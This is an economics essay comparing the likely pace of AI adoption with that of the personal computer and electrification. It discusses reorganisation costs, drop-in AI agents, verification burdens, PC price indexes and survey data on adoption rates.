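On the other hand, he describes AI reducing one cost of reorganising. The Federal Reserve used it to help update hundreds of databases. This halved the usual time, and the Fed found and fixed 30 percent more problems in testing than in earlier migrations. Old databases are one reason an office is expensive to reorganise, so *R* in the adoption condition isn't fixed. Approval rules and job descriptions will be harder to hand over to a program.

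### Firms with nothing to reorganise

Everything so far assumes that existing businesses have to change, but a technology can also spread when new businesses build themselves around it and take customers from the old ones. In early 2026 the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that AI may accelerate its own improvement, but that this won't make institutions adopt it any faster. The obvious reply is "Schumpeterian displacement", a phrase from the title of Offsetting Behaviour's blog post about that argument, *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). The economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as a process in which new firms destroy old ones.

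In the accounts office example, when everything but reorganisation was free, the old office settled for light use and a gain of $1,000 a year. A new office has no old routine to replace. It has to set up some way of closing the books anyway, so it can choose the better one from the start and gain the full $5,000. It is then $4,000 a year better off than the old office and can charge its clients less. The old office could go out of business even if every decision it made was sensible.

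Second Thoughts makes the same point about nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, and companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. Barr includes it in his most disruptive scenario, in which start-ups built around AI displace firms that can't adapt and unemployment rises sharply. The factory study also gives the point some support, because older businesses bore most of the losses.

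But replacement also takes time. If a new kind of firm starts with 1 percent of a market and doubles its share every two years, it will need about 11 years to reach half the market. If its share grows by 20 percent a year, it will need more than 21 years, roughly as long as the PC took to reach most homes. New hospitals, banks and insurers also need licences, capital and customers' trust before they can undercut existing ones. Narayanan and Kapoor add that safety rules and the fear of lawsuits will restrain newcomers too, and they approve of this.

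Electrification is a further reason for caution, because it took about 40 years even with newcomers that had no old factories to replace. David found that fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, led the way because they were building new factories and could design them around electric motors. For new firms to make AI spread much faster, they would have to enter and grow more quickly than those manufacturers did. That is plausible in software or copywriting, where a newcomer needs little more than laptops and a few clients, but much less so in hospitals.

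## Two other views: AI that installs itself, and AI that creates a new bottleneck

One of Narayanan's slides for the World Bank is titled "Adoption happens at human speed". That was true of earlier technologies, because people did all the work of fitting them into offices and factories. Some forecasters expect capable AI to do much of this work itself, which would make both the PC and the electric motor poor guides to its adoption. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey also rejects the comparison with the PC, but he thinks it is too optimistic about AI. He expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did, because people have to check its work.

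### The drop-in remote worker

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that would join a company much as a new employee does. It would read shared documents, message colleagues, join video calls and use the software the company already has. Given a large project, it would work alone for the equivalent of weeks and complete it. Chatbots couldn't do this in 2024 because they couldn't operate a computer as a person does and, by Aschenbrenner's estimate, could think coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes. He expected AI to overcome both limits by the end of 2027, though he admitted that "the error bars are large".

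He also thought there might be a "sonic boom", in which the economic value of AI jumps instead of climbing steadily. Firms that use weaker AI have to change their workflows and connect it to their own systems, which is slow and tedious. A drop-in worker would need much less of this, so the jump could come if it arrives before firms have finished fitting in the weaker models. For example, an accounts office might spend two years connecting a chatbot to its ledger, while a rival that had done nothing could then start using an agent that operates the ledger program directly.

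If so, forecasters can learn little about future AI from slow progress with today's systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the argument more generally: highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. This also makes the argument hard to test. According to the review, forecasters may have to wait and see how well more capable systems cope with real barriers.

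Some products already resemble a new colleague more than a program. Miessler's *I Think AGI Just Happened* describes Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that works in the message channels a team already uses. Anthropic tells customers to "brief it like a capable new hire". But someone at the customer's company first has to connect it to the code, documents, data warehouse and support tickets.

### What happens to the costs

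In the adoption condition, *B* > *E* + *S* + *L* + *R*, a drop-in worker would lower three of the four costs. The software cost, *S*, would fall because the agent uses the firm's existing programs and writes the missing links between them, although running an agent for weeks takes far more computing than answering a question. The learning cost, *L*, would fall because the agent learns how the firm works, and most managers already know how to brief a colleague. The reorganisation cost, *R*, would fall only partly. An agent can convert old records and draft new procedures, much as AI helped the Federal Reserve update its databases, but it can't decide which clerks move to other work or who signs the accounts.

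*R* needn't fall very far to change a firm's decision. In the accounts office example, with everything else free, light use brought a net gain of $1,000 a year and rebuilding the month-end routine only $500. If an agent takes $2,000 off the cost of reorganising, the net gain from rebuilding rises to $2,500 and the office chooses to rebuild.

However, the agent can learn only what it can find. AEI, a Washington think tank, published an account of business surveys in which managers blamed slow adoption partly on fragmented, low-quality data and on IT systems that don't connect. Such surveys are rough evidence, but the problem is familiar. A new bookkeeper who can't find out why the firm writes off certain invoices asks a colleague. An agent can ask too, but then how fast it learns depends on how fast people answer.

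### Whether slow uptake means the AI isn't good enough

If a capable AI would be easy to install, then today's AI may be hard to install because it isn't capable enough. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*: "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities." By "cope" he means a comforting excuse.

Patel borrows a question from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants can join an economy immediately if new things take so long to integrate. He argues that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and use what its other copies had learned. The employer could also avoid the risk of a bad hire by running another copy of an AI it had already vetted.

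Patel thinks companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it matched their staff, because they already hire people all the time. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions a year. He said AI companies' revenue was a ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI were that capable. That overstates the gap, since Anthropic alone had reached $9–10 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the gap was still enormous.

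Patel thinks the main missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and each job contains hundreds of such judgements. Building a training programme for each one would cost more than it saved, whereas a human assistant learns from a few corrections.

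Test results fit his diagnosis quite well. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, reports that expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as better than or equal to that of experienced professionals 83 percent of the time on OpenAI's test of workplace tasks. But the test consisted of separate tasks, and a job also includes noticing which tasks need doing.

In February 2026 Patel put his claim to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei replied that any developer can easily set up Claude Code, the company's programming agent, but individual developers and start-ups still adopt it many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers have to review it and security staff have to approve it. Executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will get it. The result, he said, is "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast".

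This is better evidence than Patel's analogy with hiring. Everyone buys the same product, so missing abilities can't easily explain why some customers take months longer than others. However, Amodei has an interest in blaming his customers' procedures rather than his product, and he agrees with Patel that AI doesn't yet match people in every area. The delay he describes counts against the claim that diffusion lag is only an excuse, but it lasts months, so it doesn't support a timetable of 20 years.

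### Limits that a better model can't remove

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject the idea of AI as "an agent in determining its future". They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI are, and should be, "external to those systems", so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. These limits include laws, slow institutions and problems that many parties have to solve together.

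They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast. An insurer's AI agent might write a letter in a second, but the customer still has to find the receipts and a surveyor still has to visit the house. In law, faster drafting may just lead both sides to draft more. OpenAI was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its products, which doesn't fit well with the view that AI installs itself, at least as of 2025.

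The drop-in worker may also have to develop as slowly as self-driving cars did. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a travel-booking agent that needs to practise on real customers, though few people want to risk having the wrong flight booked.

The analogy with immigrants has a weakness here too. A nurse who joins a hospital brings a licence, and the law already settles who is responsible if she makes a mistake. Hospitals can absorb new nurses quickly because they and the courts worked out over a long time how to employ them. Much of that work remains to be done for AI agents, however capable they are. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation or social choices could easily slow AI's spread in medicine and law.

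The fullest counter-reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a program to predict sepsis needed meetings, a contract, IT experts and training sessions. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion just types a question, and the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The group considers AI "near-trivial to integrate" because people can consult it as they would an assistant. It adds that a superintelligent AI could help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

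The 76 percent is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's 12 percent, so the two surveys evidently counted different things. A larger problem is that people can use chatbots without their institution's approval, but they can't use drop-in workers that way. A doctor can ask ChatGPT a question without telling anyone, but an agent that updates patients' records needs a login, which only the hospital can issue. The reply therefore explains the fast spread of light use better than it supports the stronger claim.

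Competition may be a better reason to expect institutions to adopt AI. Tawil notes that an AI worker needs no healthcare and works around the clock, while top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour. Firms built around AI could use those savings to undercut their competitors. Yet he expects employers to keep people to direct AI workers and check their work, especially in law, medicine and finance.

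### Frey's bottleneck

Verification is also the bottleneck in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). The scarce resource is the time of people who know enough to tell whether an AI's output is right and who will answer for it if it isn't. Frey calls this burden the "verification tax".

He argues that earlier digital tools largely avoided the tax because of the kind of work they did. PCs and the web sped up calculation and made information easier to find. An article found online was the same as the one on the library shelf. A spreadsheet with the wrong sales figures gave the wrong total, but "it did not invent arithmetic", so an accountant who had checked the figures and formulas could trust the sums. Generative AI writes the memo, contract or program itself. Its mistakes can look plausible, so finding them takes the expertise that the AI was supposed to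 replace.

Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which filed an emergency motion containing citations that an AI had made up. The firm's own reviewers missed the errors before the opposing lawyers caught them.

A simple formula shows how the tax limits the gain:

time per task with AI = *g* + *v* + *p* × *r*

Here *g* is the time spent on instructions and waiting, *v* is the time spent checking, *p* is the chance that the draft needs repair and *r* is how long a repair takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawyer needs ten hours to write a motion alone. With AI she spends one hour on instructions and four on checking, and one draft in four needs eight hours of repair, so a motion takes her seven hours on average. If a better model cuts the share of bad drafts to one in 20, the average falls to 5.4 hours. But as long as she has to check every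 citation, a better model can't bring the average below four hours.

The tax reduces *B* in the adoption condition. If checking the agent's entries costs the accounts office $2,000 a year, the net gain from rebuilding its routine falls from $2,500 back to $500, and the office returns to light use of the agent.

Frey uses two experiments to show that the tax varies with the task. AI helped in the call centre because the answers were standardised and easy to judge. But in a randomised trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19 percent longer with AI tools, largely because of the time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since, so that figure is no guide to programming in late 2026.

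Better models may still worsen the shortage of people who can check AI's work. An agent that moves money or deletes a database can do damage before anybody reads its output, and a firm running many agents has more output to read. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic itself was calling human attention the bottleneck, in an article headlined "An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and so train fewer people who could do that checking later.

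The best answer to Frey is that firms have always had to check human work too. A partner reads a junior lawyer's draft and an auditor samples a clerk's entries, but neither redoes the whole job. Frey's argument depends on how much more checking AI needs than the person it replaces, which he doesn't estimate. Some checking is also much quicker than the work itself, as when a programmer runs automatic tests or a clerk sees whether the accounts balance.

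Firms and courts can make checking easier as well. Frey wants them to build "verification infrastructure", such as audit trails, records of where each claim came from and clear standards of diligence. Christian Catalini, an economist whose work he cites, is more hopeful. In an interview with the futures magazine Farsight, he contrasts a "hollow economy", full of output that nobody has verified, with an "augmented economy", in which verification keeps up with the machines and the gains are historic.

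So the tax is real, but Frey hasn't shown that it will stay high enough, in enough occupations, to keep AI's gains below those of the computer boom around 2000. He may be right that courts, insurers and professional bodies will adapt more slowly than the models improve. That is close to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

### What each view predicts

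All these views are compatible with hundreds of millions of people using chatbots. They differ on what should happen inside firms.

| What governs the pace | Distinctive prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and ease of use (McAfee) | AI transforms ordinary firms this decade, even if agents never become drop-in workers | By 2030 nearly everyone uses AI but firms work much as before |
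| Reorganisation (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Better models barely change the pace, and change takes decades | Ordinary firms reorganise within a few years of getting a much better model |
| AI's ability to fit itself in (Aschenbrenner) | AI's economic value jumps, and firms that ignored earlier AI catch up quickly | Agents that can do whole jobs still need long installation projects |
| Missing abilities (Patel) | AI companies earn hundreds of billions a year by 2030, and trillions only once AI learns on the job and gains other missing abilities | AI matches human staff, yet firms are slow to take it on |
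| Verification (Frey) | Gains cluster where checking is cheap, and even firms that have reorganised get less from AI than they got from computers | Law, medicine and finance make large gains while experts still check everything |

Aschenbrenner and Frey could both be right. Agents might integrate themselves into an insurer's work within a month and then draft more claim decisions than its staff can review. Surveys would show rapid adoption, but the insurer would settle hardly any more claims each week.

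## What delayed the PC: price, software, training or reorganisation

The PC took about twenty years to reach most American homes, and it didn't clearly raise national productivity until the mid-1990s. The case against using the PC as a guide to AI assumes that the cost of equipment, software and training held the PC back, but these two delays had partly different causes.

### What a PC cost

IBM launched its PC in August 1981 at $1,565, or about $5,700 in today's money. That bought 16 kilobytes of memory and a keyboard, but no disk drive or screen. IBM estimated that a more useful system, with one disk drive and a screen, would cost around $3,000, or nearly $11,000 today.

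To measure how quickly computers became cheaper, economists use a *hedonic* price index, which compares machines of the same quality. They collect the prices of hundreds of models and fit an equation such as

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(memory) + *c* × ln(speed) + *d* × ln(disk capacity)

in which *a* can differ from year to year. The change in *a* gives the change in price for an identical machine. If *a* falls by 0.33, for example, the same machine costs 28 percent less.

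*Price Indexes for Microcomputers* (Berndt and Griliches, 1990) used this method on 1,265 price observations from 1982 to 1988 and found that the price of a computer of given quality fell by about 28 percent a year after inflation. At that rate, the average new model of 1982, which cost $3,618, would have cost about $500 by 1988. Yet the average new model of 1988 cost $3,508, because manufacturers had put the savings into better computers, with more than ten times the memory and three times the speed. *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* (Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, 1993) found a similar gap for 1989 to 1992, when quality-adjusted prices fell by about 30 percent a year and average prices by only 11 percent.

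*Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, 2000) extended the record to 1999. The second price column below converts the paper's averages into 1981 dollars using the consumer price index.

| Year | Average desktop price | In 1981 dollars | Memory (megabytes) | Speed (megahertz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $2,243 | $2,243 | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| 1988 | $2,992 | about $2,300 | 0.9 | 13 |
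| 1992 | $3,399 | about $2,200 | 5.2 | 29 |
| 1999 | $1,255 | about $690 | 70 | 414 |

After inflation, the average desktop cost about as much in 1992 as in 1981, and its price then fell by more than two-thirds in seven years. These averages are rough because they count every model equally, regardless of sales, and from 1989 they use list prices, which were often higher than what people paid. The 1992 figure is therefore probably too high, but it's hard to find a steep fall in what a typical buyer spent during the 1980s.

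The quality-adjusted figures are less certain than they look. From the same data on desktops, Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport calculated one price index that fell by 41 percent a year between 1994 and 1999 and another that fell by 24 percent. *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025), a post on the software blog The Shape of Code, also questions whether the small machines sold before the IBM PC belong in the same index as later ones. For a family deciding whether to buy a computer, though, the price on the label mattered more than the price per unit of memory.

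Fewer than a quarter of American homes had a computer in 1993, and about half did by 2000. That timing fits the view that price kept PCs out of homes, although cheap computers had existed long before. The Commodore 64 went on sale in 1982 for $595 and cost about $200 a year later. Millions of families bought one, largely for games, but most families didn't, and a $200 computer couldn't run the programs people used at work.

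Price was less of an obstacle for offices. A $3,000 PC that lasted four years cost $750 a year, a small fraction of a clerk's salary, so an employer who knew what to use it for could usually afford it.

### When useful software arrived

Offices soon had a reason to buy a personal computer. In 1979 Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, on the Apple II. A manager could change one figure in a budget and see the totals update, instead of having a clerk redo the sheet with a calculator. Lotus 1-2-3, released for the IBM PC in January 1983, was faster and added charts and a simple database. Typists had WordStar by 1979 and could use WordPerfect on an IBM PC from 1982.

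Software for calculating and writing, the two main uses of an office PC, was thus available within two years of IBM's launch. A lack of useful programs can't by itself explain why national productivity took another twelve years to pick up. It explains more of the delay in homes, where few people needed a spreadsheet. The web gave families a better reason to buy a computer, but easy-to-use browsers appeared only in 1993 and 1994. Prices were falling at the same time, so no one can fully separate the effect of the web from that of cheaper computers.

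The price of memory also delayed some of the software. Windows 3.0, released in 1990, needed about a megabyte of memory to run reasonably well. According to Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, the average desktop model had 0.3 megabytes in 1985, 0.7 in 1987 and 1.8 in 1990. Cheaper memory made better software possible, including graphical interfaces, which were easier to learn because people didn't have to memorise commands. Price, software and training were therefore partly sequential obstacles, since progress on each eased the next.

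### Who learned to use it

In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993), the economist Alan Krueger used Census Bureau surveys from 1984 and 1989 to compare workers who used computers with those who didn't. College graduates were far more likely than high-school dropouts to use a computer at work, and people who used one earned 10 to 15 percent more than otherwise similar people who didn't. If employers paid that much extra for computer skills, the skills must have been scarce and slow to acquire.

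But John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found in 1997 that German workers who used a pencil at work earned a similar wage premium. Using a pencil is not a scarce skill, but well-paid people tend to have desk jobs, where they use both pencils and computers. Krueger's premium is therefore weak evidence that learning to use a PC was expensive.

David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger found in *Computing Inequality* (1998) that industries that used computers more intensively shifted faster towards educated workers. They estimated that computers might explain 30 to 50 percent of the acceleration in demand for such workers since 1970. This would count as a training delay only if the reason was that computers were hard to operate. The reason could equally be that once software did the routine copying and adding, the work that remained called for more judgement.

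The early users also included many people without degrees. Bick and colleagues note that women at first used computers at work more than men did, because secretaries and other administrative staff took them up quickly. A word processor was clearly useful to a secretary who retyped letters all day, and her employer had a reason to pay for training. Autor later found that most American temporary-work agencies offered free computer training, even though trainees could take the skill to another employer. Agencies could hardly have afforded this if basic training had taken very long.

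Staff still had to learn after the training course ended. In the mid-1990s the consultancy Gartner estimated that an office PC cost a company nearly $10,000 a year, mostly in people's time rather than equipment. That included the hours staff spent sorting out problems and helping colleagues. Gartner sold advice on cutting such costs, so its estimate may be high. Still, learning seems to have been a steady expense that made each PC less worthwhile, but there's little sign that it delayed office adoption by a decade.

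### What large offices had to reinvent

By the late 1980s PCs were common in American business, but payroll, bank accounts and airline reservations still ran on mainframes, large central computers maintained by specialists. Technologists proposed replacing these with *client/server* systems, in which the PC on each desk (the client) would handle what the user saw and typed, and smaller shared computers (the servers) would keep the records. The trade press expected companies to switch quickly.

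Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 mainframe sites from 1989 to 1994, nearly 60 percent of all mainframe users in the United States. By the end, 60 percent had installed some hardware of the kind used for servers, but only 15 percent had given up their last mainframe. About a fifth of the sites dropped out of the survey, but even excluding those, fewer than one in five had stopped using mainframes.

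Bresnahan and Greenstein used the order in which sites moved to test what set the pace. Organisations with complicated systems went last. They had the most to gain from something easier to use, so they should have gone first if benefits had determined the timing. Sites that mainly did scientific calculations began earliest. Banks, insurers and state governments, which used computers in nearly every procedure, were among the slowest. Bresnahan and Greenstein put about 45 percent of sites in this slow group and 20 percent in the fast one.

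They concluded that the bottleneck was *co-invention*, the inventing users must do themselves to fit a technology to their own work. Co-invention, they wrote, "is the invention of a purpose for the system's output". An insurer that changes its claims system, for example, also has to decide who may approve a claim, what a supervisor sees and which forms to drop. Vendors could sell the same server to thousands of customers, but each customer had to work out its own procedures. Engineers moved first, and their experience was of limited use to the banks that followed.

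They also tested two popular explanations for the delay: that IBM and other vendors had locked customers in, and that computer departments resisted change to protect their jobs. Sites with complex systems and a lot of software written by their own staff did start later, as the second explanation predicts. But they were no slower to finish, which we would not expect if the staff were trying to stop the change. Sites with close ties to a vendor also tended to start late but showed little sign of finishing late.

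Early customers faced other obstacles besides reorganisation. They couldn't easily buy basic programming tools for the new systems, and programmers who understood them were scarce and expensive. The new systems were also less reliable, which matters more to a bank than to a research laboratory. Many sites ran the old and new systems side by side for months in case the new one failed, though this became less common as the software improved. Some of the apparent cost of co-invention may therefore have been the cost of immature software.

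Cheaper machines would have helped only a little. Hardware typically made up a fifth to a quarter of a central computer facility's budget, so even free hardware would have left at least three-quarters of the cost.

This study was about replacing mainframes. PCs had already spread to individual desks without any of this upheaval because, as Bresnahan and Greenstein point out, people used them for new purposes and left the old systems largely as they were. A clerk could start using Lotus 1-2-3 while the official accounts stayed on the mainframe. The need to reorganise therefore delayed the point at which PCs changed the main work of the business, but did little to stop offices from buying them.

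Part of the change came through new companies. Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of American payroll workers by 1998. From 1982 to 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of about a million. New firms always replace some old ones, so computers can't account for the whole 42 percent. Esposito and Zhang find that existing firms lost ground early in the industries most exposed to automation. They have much weaker evidence that new firms later made up the loss.

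### How long computers took to pay off

If reorganising takes years, a firm's computers should become more productive as the firm adapts to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, tested this on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in each firm's productivity with changes in its use of computers, over one year and over longer periods.

Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as they cost, like an ordinary investment. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. If computers account for 1 percent of a firm's costs and the firm buys 50 percent more of them, an ordinary return would raise output by about 0.5 percent. A return five times as large would raise it by about 2.5 percent, far more than the machines alone should produce. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the extra to slow and expensive changes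 that accompanied the computers, the kind of unrecorded investment behind the productivity J-curve.

Measurement error could also explain why the effect seems to grow with time. Errors in measuring a firm's computers matter more over one year, when the true change is small, than over seven. They would make the one-year effect look too small, so the effect would seem to grow even if firms got the whole benefit at once. Well-run firms may also buy more computers and, for unrelated reasons, grow faster. The result is good evidence that computers came with something valuable that the accounts missed, but weaker evidence of exactly how long firms took to build it.

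Other work by the same pair suggests that firms needed to reorganise to benefit from computers. AcaWiki's summary of their 1998 article, *Beyond the productivity paradox*, reports that firms which combined computers with decentralised decision-making were about 5 percent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had done nothing. This is hard to explain if price was the only obstacle, because the firms that did badly had already paid for the machines.

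### Solow's remark and the boom that followed

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The statistics did show strong productivity growth among computer makers, which *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts at nearly 3 percent a year in the 1980s. But most computers went to service industries such as banking and retail, where there was no clear evidence of large gains. Economists also measure service output badly. A bank that lets customers withdraw cash at midnight provides a better service, but the statistics may not count that as higher output.

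A simpler explanation is that computers made up only a small part of the economy's equipment, even if they were visible in every office. In growth accounting, the method economists use to estimate productivity growth, the contribution of computers is roughly their share of national income multiplied by the growth in computers per hour worked. If computers earn 1 percent of national income and their number per hour worked grows by 20 percent a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. If their share rises to 2 percent, they add 0.4 points. If so, Solow's puzzle can be explained without reorganisation, and it would have faded once computers became cheap enough for firms to buy many more of them.

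In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that output per hour in American business grew by about 1.6 percent a year from 1974 to 1995 and 3.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, after which growth fell back to its earlier rate. They attribute about a quarter of the extra 1.5 percentage points to the use of more computers, software and communications equipment, and another quarter to greater efficiency in making that equipment, mainly among chip makers. The remaining half came mostly from firms elsewhere in the economy getting more out of the same equipment and labour.

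The quarter of the gain that came from using computers fits the price explanation well, because falling prices led firms to buy more of them. The gains from making computers are not evidence of how well anyone used them. Gains from reorganisation would appear mainly in the remaining half, along with every other improvement that the accounts don't identify. The best-known example of reorganisation is in retail, where the McKinsey Global Institute (2001) credited much of the gain to Walmart, which had built its stores, warehouses and suppliers into a single system, and to competitors that copied it. Both computers and large shops on the edge of town were essential to that system.

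In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt report that computers were linked to higher productivity in individual firms well before the link appeared in national figures. This suggests that the national figures lagged partly because it took time for enough firms to use computers well.

### One after another, or side by side

Removing an obstacle saves time only if something else had to wait for it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's recollection of going online suggested. Suppose, to use invented figures, that prices took 10 years to fall far enough, software took 8 years to become useful, training took 5 and reorganisation took 15. Suppose also that a newer technology needed only the reorganisation. The table shows how many years it would save if the PC's delays ran one after another, if they ran side by side, and if offices could start reorganising in year seven, once enough desks had PCs.

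| | Total delay | With only reorganisation left | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 38 | 15 | 23 |
| Reorganisation starts in year seven | 22 | 15 | 7 |
| Side by side | 15 | 15 | 0 |

For PCs at work, the evidence favours a case in between, probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Firms began to learn and reorganise before PCs became cheap. Offices had spreadsheets by 1983, secretaries were already learning word processing, and the firms Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied were getting large long-run gains from computers before the steep fall in prices. The sites Bresnahan and Greenstein studied were also dealing with poor software, scarce skills and new procedures all at once.

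Some steps did depend on earlier ones. Graphical programs needed cheap memory, and a company couldn't move its records to a network of PCs until it had enough PCs to connect. Free and powerful computers in 1981 would therefore have made some of the later changes happen sooner. It is much harder to say how many years they would have saved, because prices, software and skills improved together in the early 1990s.

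Home adoption better fits the view of people who reject the PC's timetable as a guide to AI. Families had no departments to redesign, so reorganisation can't have delayed their purchases by much. The main obstacles were price and the lack of a good reason to own a computer, and both eased in the 1990s. Because these changes overlapped, we can't tell from the record whether most families would have bought a $700 PC in 1985, when there was no web.

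## Is AI being taken up faster than the PC was?

In October 1984 the Census Bureau asked Americans whether they used a computer, and 40 years later Bick, Blandin and Deming asked almost the same question about generative AI. Most claims that AI is spreading faster than the PC did go back to this comparison. It shows a large lead for AI at home and a smaller one at work, which appeared only after the economists revised their figures.

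### One question, 40 years apart

The economists used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. Where practical, it uses the exact wording of the Current Population Survey, the government survey that produces the monthly unemployment rate. Deming told the Harvard Gazette that they also kept the earlier questions about computers and the internet in their original order, but replaced those technologies with generative AI.

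A pilot survey in June 2024 received 2,551 responses. The main results combine 5,014 responses from August and 5,329 from November. Respondents came from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which isn't a random sample of the country. Bick and colleagues therefore set targets for age, sex, education and income, dropped anyone who answered too quickly, and weighted the remaining responses to match the official survey.

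Weighting can't correct for everything, since people who answer surveys online may be keener on new technology. But a Pew Research Center survey that recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access, supports the results. Pew found in February 2024 that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, and Bick and colleagues found 29 percent some months later.

One difference between the questionnaires probably makes AI use look lower relative to PC use. The 2024 survey defined generative AI and asked whether people had heard of it. About a quarter hadn't, so they skipped the other questions and counted as non-users, even if they had been reading AI summaries above their search results.

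The table compares computer use three years after IBM launched its PC with AI use about two years after ChatGPT's launch, as reported in the February 2025 version of the paper.

| | Computer, 1984 | Generative AI, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use, all adults aged 18–64 | 20% | 40% |
| Use for work, employed adults | 25% | 27% |
| Use at home (computer) or outside work (AI) | 5% | 34% |

AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work. At work, adoption of the two was so close that the economists called AI's "as fast as" the PC's.

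### How a tie became a lead

By the time *Management Science* published their paper, Bick and colleagues had concluded that AI's adoption at work was "faster than" the PC's. They had revised their estimate of total use from 39 to 45 percent, and of weekly use at work from 23 to 27 percent. Both sets of estimates describe late 2024, so new users can't explain the increase.

The revision raised the estimated share of workers using AI for their jobs in August 2024 from 28 percent to 33.3 percent. The first figure is from NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a summary of the first version, and the second is from the economists' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The economists must have changed which responses they kept, how they weighted them or how they classified users.

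The change, whatever it was, added about five percentage points, while a further year of growth added only four. The comparison for 2024 therefore depended heavily on how economists processed the survey answers. AI and the PC were used equally at work according to the original figures, but AI led by about seven points after the revision.

This matters less now that more people use AI. By May 2026, 45.2 percent of workers used it for their jobs. The companion series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* stood at 54.8 percent, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* at 61.8 percent.

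Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the same survey, shows that the share of workers using AI for their jobs fell by nearly five points in the next wave, to 40.5 percent in August 2026. Total use hardly moved, at 60.8 percent. The tracker's nine surveys average about 4,500 people each, of whom perhaps 3,300 have jobs. With samples of that size, chance alone would rarely move the work figure by more than two and a half points between waves, or somewhat more after weighting. The fall therefore looks like more than sampling noise, but it could reflect summer holidays or a change in who answered.

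Other surveys don't settle the matter. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that Hartley and colleagues also found a fall in use at work, while Gallup found a rise. In Census Bureau data published in August 2026, about 55 percent of workers said they used AI on the job, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* Two reputable surveys of the same workforce differ by nearly 15 points, so comparisons of either with 1984 call for caution.

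### Where the count starts

Later rounds of the government survey found that 37 percent of workers used a computer in 1989, 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003. Esposito and Zhang compare these figures with the 45 percent who used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Counting from the first ready-made PCs in 1977 and GPT-2 in 2019, they find that AI took about seven years to reach a level that took the PC 16 years. Bick and colleagues count from the mass-market launches of the PC in 1981 and AI in 2022, which makes AI's lead larger.

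| PC counted from | AI counted from | Years for the PC to reach 46% | Years for AI to reach 45% | AI's speed relative to the PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC, 1981 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 12 | 3.5 | 3.4 times |
| First ready-made PCs, 1977 | GPT-2, 2019 | 16 | 7.25 | 2.2 times |
| IBM PC, 1981 | GPT-2, 2019 | 12 | 7.25 | 1.7 times |

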